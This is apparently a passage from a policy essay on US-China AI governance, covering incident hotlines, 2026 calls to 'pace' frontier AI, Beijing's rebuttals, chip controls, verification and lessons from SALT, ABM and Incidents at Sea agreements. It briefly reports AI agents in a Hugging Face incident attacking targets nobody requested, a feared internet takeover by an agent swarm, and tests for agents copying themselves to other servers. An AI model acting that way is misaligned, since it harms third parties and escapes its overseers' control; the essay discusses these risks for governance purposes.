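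Risse doesn't discuss the incident channel, but the argument also applies to it. Suppose the United States and China sign a statement that governments must keep AI under control and prevent its abuse. China's internet regulator could cite it to defend the political tests for chatbots, because in Beijing "abuse" could include a satirical video of Xi. Beijing's readout of the September summit, as Lonergan quotes it, already says that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

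The sentence might also be empty, since every government could sign it and carry on exactly as before.

Supporters of limited agreements have a good reply to the worry that a deal would legitimize Chinese censorship. China built its censorship system without a treaty with Washington and would keep it if the talks collapsed. A narrow agreement would also be hard to use as a justification for censorship. If two governments promise to warn each other when an AI agent gets into the other's power grid, that promise could not easily be read as permission to delete a post about Tiananmen.

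The reply works less well for technical cooperation. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on alignment and control, and wants the United States to do so even if China doesn't. It argues that when a country keeps a good safety technique secret, someone else is more likely to build an uncontrollable model. But a technique that makes a model follow its developer's instructions more reliably also helps a developer whose instructions come from a censor. Research on sealing test environments has much less of this problem, so it would be a safer subject for a first exchange.

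Risse finds that none of the three powers meets all the requirements for AI governance that serves human rights, and criticises the United States and the EU as well as China. If critics make a commitment to rights a condition for cooperation, that standard would therefore rule out any agreement among the three. The critics' objection is strong against broad declarations about "control" but fairly weak against a text that names a specific danger and a specific response.

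### The calls to slow down, and China's reply

An argument between American executives and Chinese newspapers in September 2026 suggests that rivalry can block cooperation even when both sides understand each other's terms. It stemmed from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and outrun people's ability to control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" this work.

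On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same flaws might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. By "pacing" he meant that companies could keep training models but should take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders should confirm it.

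Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

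Other executives responded quickly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

But the essay also said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" and called for the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Beijing's response focused on that part. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial said the essay's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global governance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained more mildly of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back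 at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The newspaper then attacked the executives' motives. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. Chinese analysts told the paper that audits and safety tests would burden smaller competitors more than the leading companies. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, had made a similar accusation.

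These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show that the danger is invented. A company can profit from a safety rule that is also a good idea. Global Times has an interest too, since China's open-weight models are a large part of what a slowdown might restrict.

The Chinese reading has some basis in Anthropic's own writing. In an earlier essay on the year 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A reader of that essay could easily take "pacing" to mean that China should slow down and stay behind.

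However, the two sides disagreed about who should slow down, who should get chips and who should go first, not about the meaning of control. Both used "loss of control" to mean a danger to everyone. The Global Times editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

Many American politicians, in turn, rejected a slowdown because they feared it would help China. Four days before the essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Trump dismissed the executives' calls and said that "whoever wins AI wins". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. The Chinese experts it cites concluded that supporters and opponents of a slowdown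 both wanted to contain China.

### Chips and the problem of checking

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society posed the Chinese side's question: if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting the country's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the chip restrictions the United States has imposed since October 2022 have blocked progress towards an international safety regime, because no rules can work globally without Chinese companies and the Chinese government. It blames the belief that whoever first builds AI with general human-level ability will gain a decisive advantage. If both governments believe this, each has a reason to stop the other from building it, perhaps by attacking its data centres.

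This proved too pessimistic about small agreements, since the two countries set up their dialogue and incident channel while the restrictions were in force. The essay may still be right about large agreements. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States be ready to threaten China's AI progress by throttling trade, so that a mutual deal becomes the better option for China. That might change Beijing's mind, but it would also look a lot like what Global Times had accused the Americans of planning.

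Even a deal that treated both countries equally would need a way to check compliance. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if laboratories in several countries stopped together, with effective verification. A laboratory that stopped alone would only fall behind. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technology can partly replace trust, so that with the right tools both countries could slow down "without having to naively trust one another". Inspectors might, for example, compare the electricity a data centre uses with the training runs its owner has declared.

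*Local detours on a narrow path* notes that China lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civil nuclear sites alongside Chinese regulators. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, but it is limited because China is a recognised nuclear power and chooses which sites to offer for inspection. A trained model is also easier to hide than a reactor, since someone can copy it onto a few hard drives.

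It isn't clear who would do the checking either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a settled system for governing frontier AI, and that technical, security and diplomatic work is spread over many agencies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to start preparing verification measures and to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. Starting with verification seems right, since the governments might otherwise sign a limit that nobody could measure.

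### What arms control shows about definitions

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed important agreements without agreeing on what some of the terms meant. The results depended on what the agreements used those terms for.

The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers the United States and the Soviet Union had for long-range missiles. It also barred both countries from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The Americans formally stated that they would count any missile as heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union didn't accept this definition and later replaced many of its light missiles with the much larger SS-19. American critics couldn't point to any agreed definition that the SS-19 violated.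 In 1979, the two countries defined a heavy missile in SALT II and set the threshold just above the SS-19.

The undefined word allowed one side to build something it wanted that the agreement might otherwise have limited. The agreement as a whole still worked because satellites could count launchers. An AI agreement that limited "frontier models" without defining them would have the same weakness, without satellites to help check compliance.

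A definition can also fail years after it is agreed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, from the same year, limited systems for shooting down missiles and defined them as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop space-based defences that might use lasers, announced that the treaty's limits on development and testing didn't cover such new technologies. Moscow and many US senators rejected this reading, and the administration said it would keep to the stricter one in practice. The word "currently" had seemed harmless in 1972, but by 1985 new technology had given the US government a strong reason to read it differently.

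AI is changing faster than missile defence did. A limit based on how companies train models today could be out of date within a year or two, so negotiators would need a regular way to revise it. SALT I and the ABM Treaty had a permanent commission where the United States and the Soviet Union could raise and discuss questions about compliance, though it couldn't force them to agree.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also from 1972, worked with far fewer agreed definitions. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to signal their manoeuvres. It defined "ship", "aircraft" and "formation", but not "incident", and it set no minimum distance. The two navies met every year to go through complaints. Dangerous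 encounters became less common, although the countries still disagreed about what American warships were doing near the Soviet coast.

This is the best precedent for the AI incident channel. The captains needed only a short list of things to do and avoid, not a common theory of naval power. The AI version is harder, though, because a captain can usually see which navy is pointing a gun at him, while Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

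Rivals can also agree on words without agreeing on much else. In 2015 the five recognised nuclear powers published a glossary of more than 200 nuclear terms in their languages, in a project led by China. It limited no weapons, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since. A similar AI glossary would help interpreters avoid translating *zizhu kekong* as "self-controlled", but it is unlikely to lead to limits on AI by itself.

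The US-China hotlines failed because Chinese officials either had no instructions yet or didn't want to talk, not because the two sides misunderstood each other's terms. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. An AI channel could also go unanswered in a crisis. The Center for American Progress recommends a red phone despite this mixed history, which is reasonable, since an unreliable line is still better than none.

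### Which agreements need a shared definition

Governments can warn each other about AI without sharing a definition of control, as long as they agree on a few examples of what warrants a warning and have an office that answers. If one government sends a warning that the other considers unnecessary, they lose only the time spent on a phone call.

Exchanging test methods doesn't require a shared definition of control either, but each side has to describe exactly what its test measures, or the confusion over dangerous chemicals would return. An American tester could explain how to check whether an agent will copy itself to another server when it gets the chance, and a Chinese tester could run the same check without deciding whether a successful copy counts as "loss of control".

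Limits, by contrast, need a precise definition of whatever they restrict, though this doesn't have to be "control", because somebody will want to build right up to them. Suppose the two countries banned training runs above 10^27 operations. A laboratory uses 9 × 10^26 on the training run itself and another 3 × 10^26 to have an older model write practice problems. The total is 1.2 × 10^27, so the laboratory has broken the agreement only if the practice problems count. This is the same problem as with heavy missiles, and American and European rules already differ on whether to count such problems. Amodei's idea of taking "adequate time" to make a model safe would need even more work before it could go into a treaty.

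Verification needs the same precision, because an inspector has to know what counts as a violation. But the governments don't need to share a motive. If China accepted a limit on chips to protect the Party and the United States accepted it to protect its power grid, inspectors would still count chips the same way in both countries.

The different meanings of control therefore make broad declarations nearly worthless, but warnings and technical exchanges depend more on whether the United States and China are willing to talk to each other. The main obstacles to agreements to limit AI are rivalry and the difficulty of verification. Experts could probably write a workable definition of a training run in a few months, but nobody has yet found terms on chips that both Washington and Beijing would accept.

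### Would a deal without the EU be enough?

China and the United States can agree to warn each other about escaped AI agents without the European Union. Neither needs the EU's permission, and waiting for a wider agreement would only delay the first warning. The EU would still need its own channel for receiving warnings, or a promise that the two countries would pass them on.

A limit on the largest training runs could also begin with two countries, but it would be difficult to keep it to two. France has a frontier developer in Mistral, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid the limit could look for computing power in a country that hadn't signed. The EU also has a strong position in the supply chain, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Cairo Review describes how the American restrictions of 2022 drew in the Netherlands against its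 will. A US-China agreement that depended on controlling the supply of chips would need Dutch cooperation too, and would probably get it more easily if Europeans had helped to write the terms.
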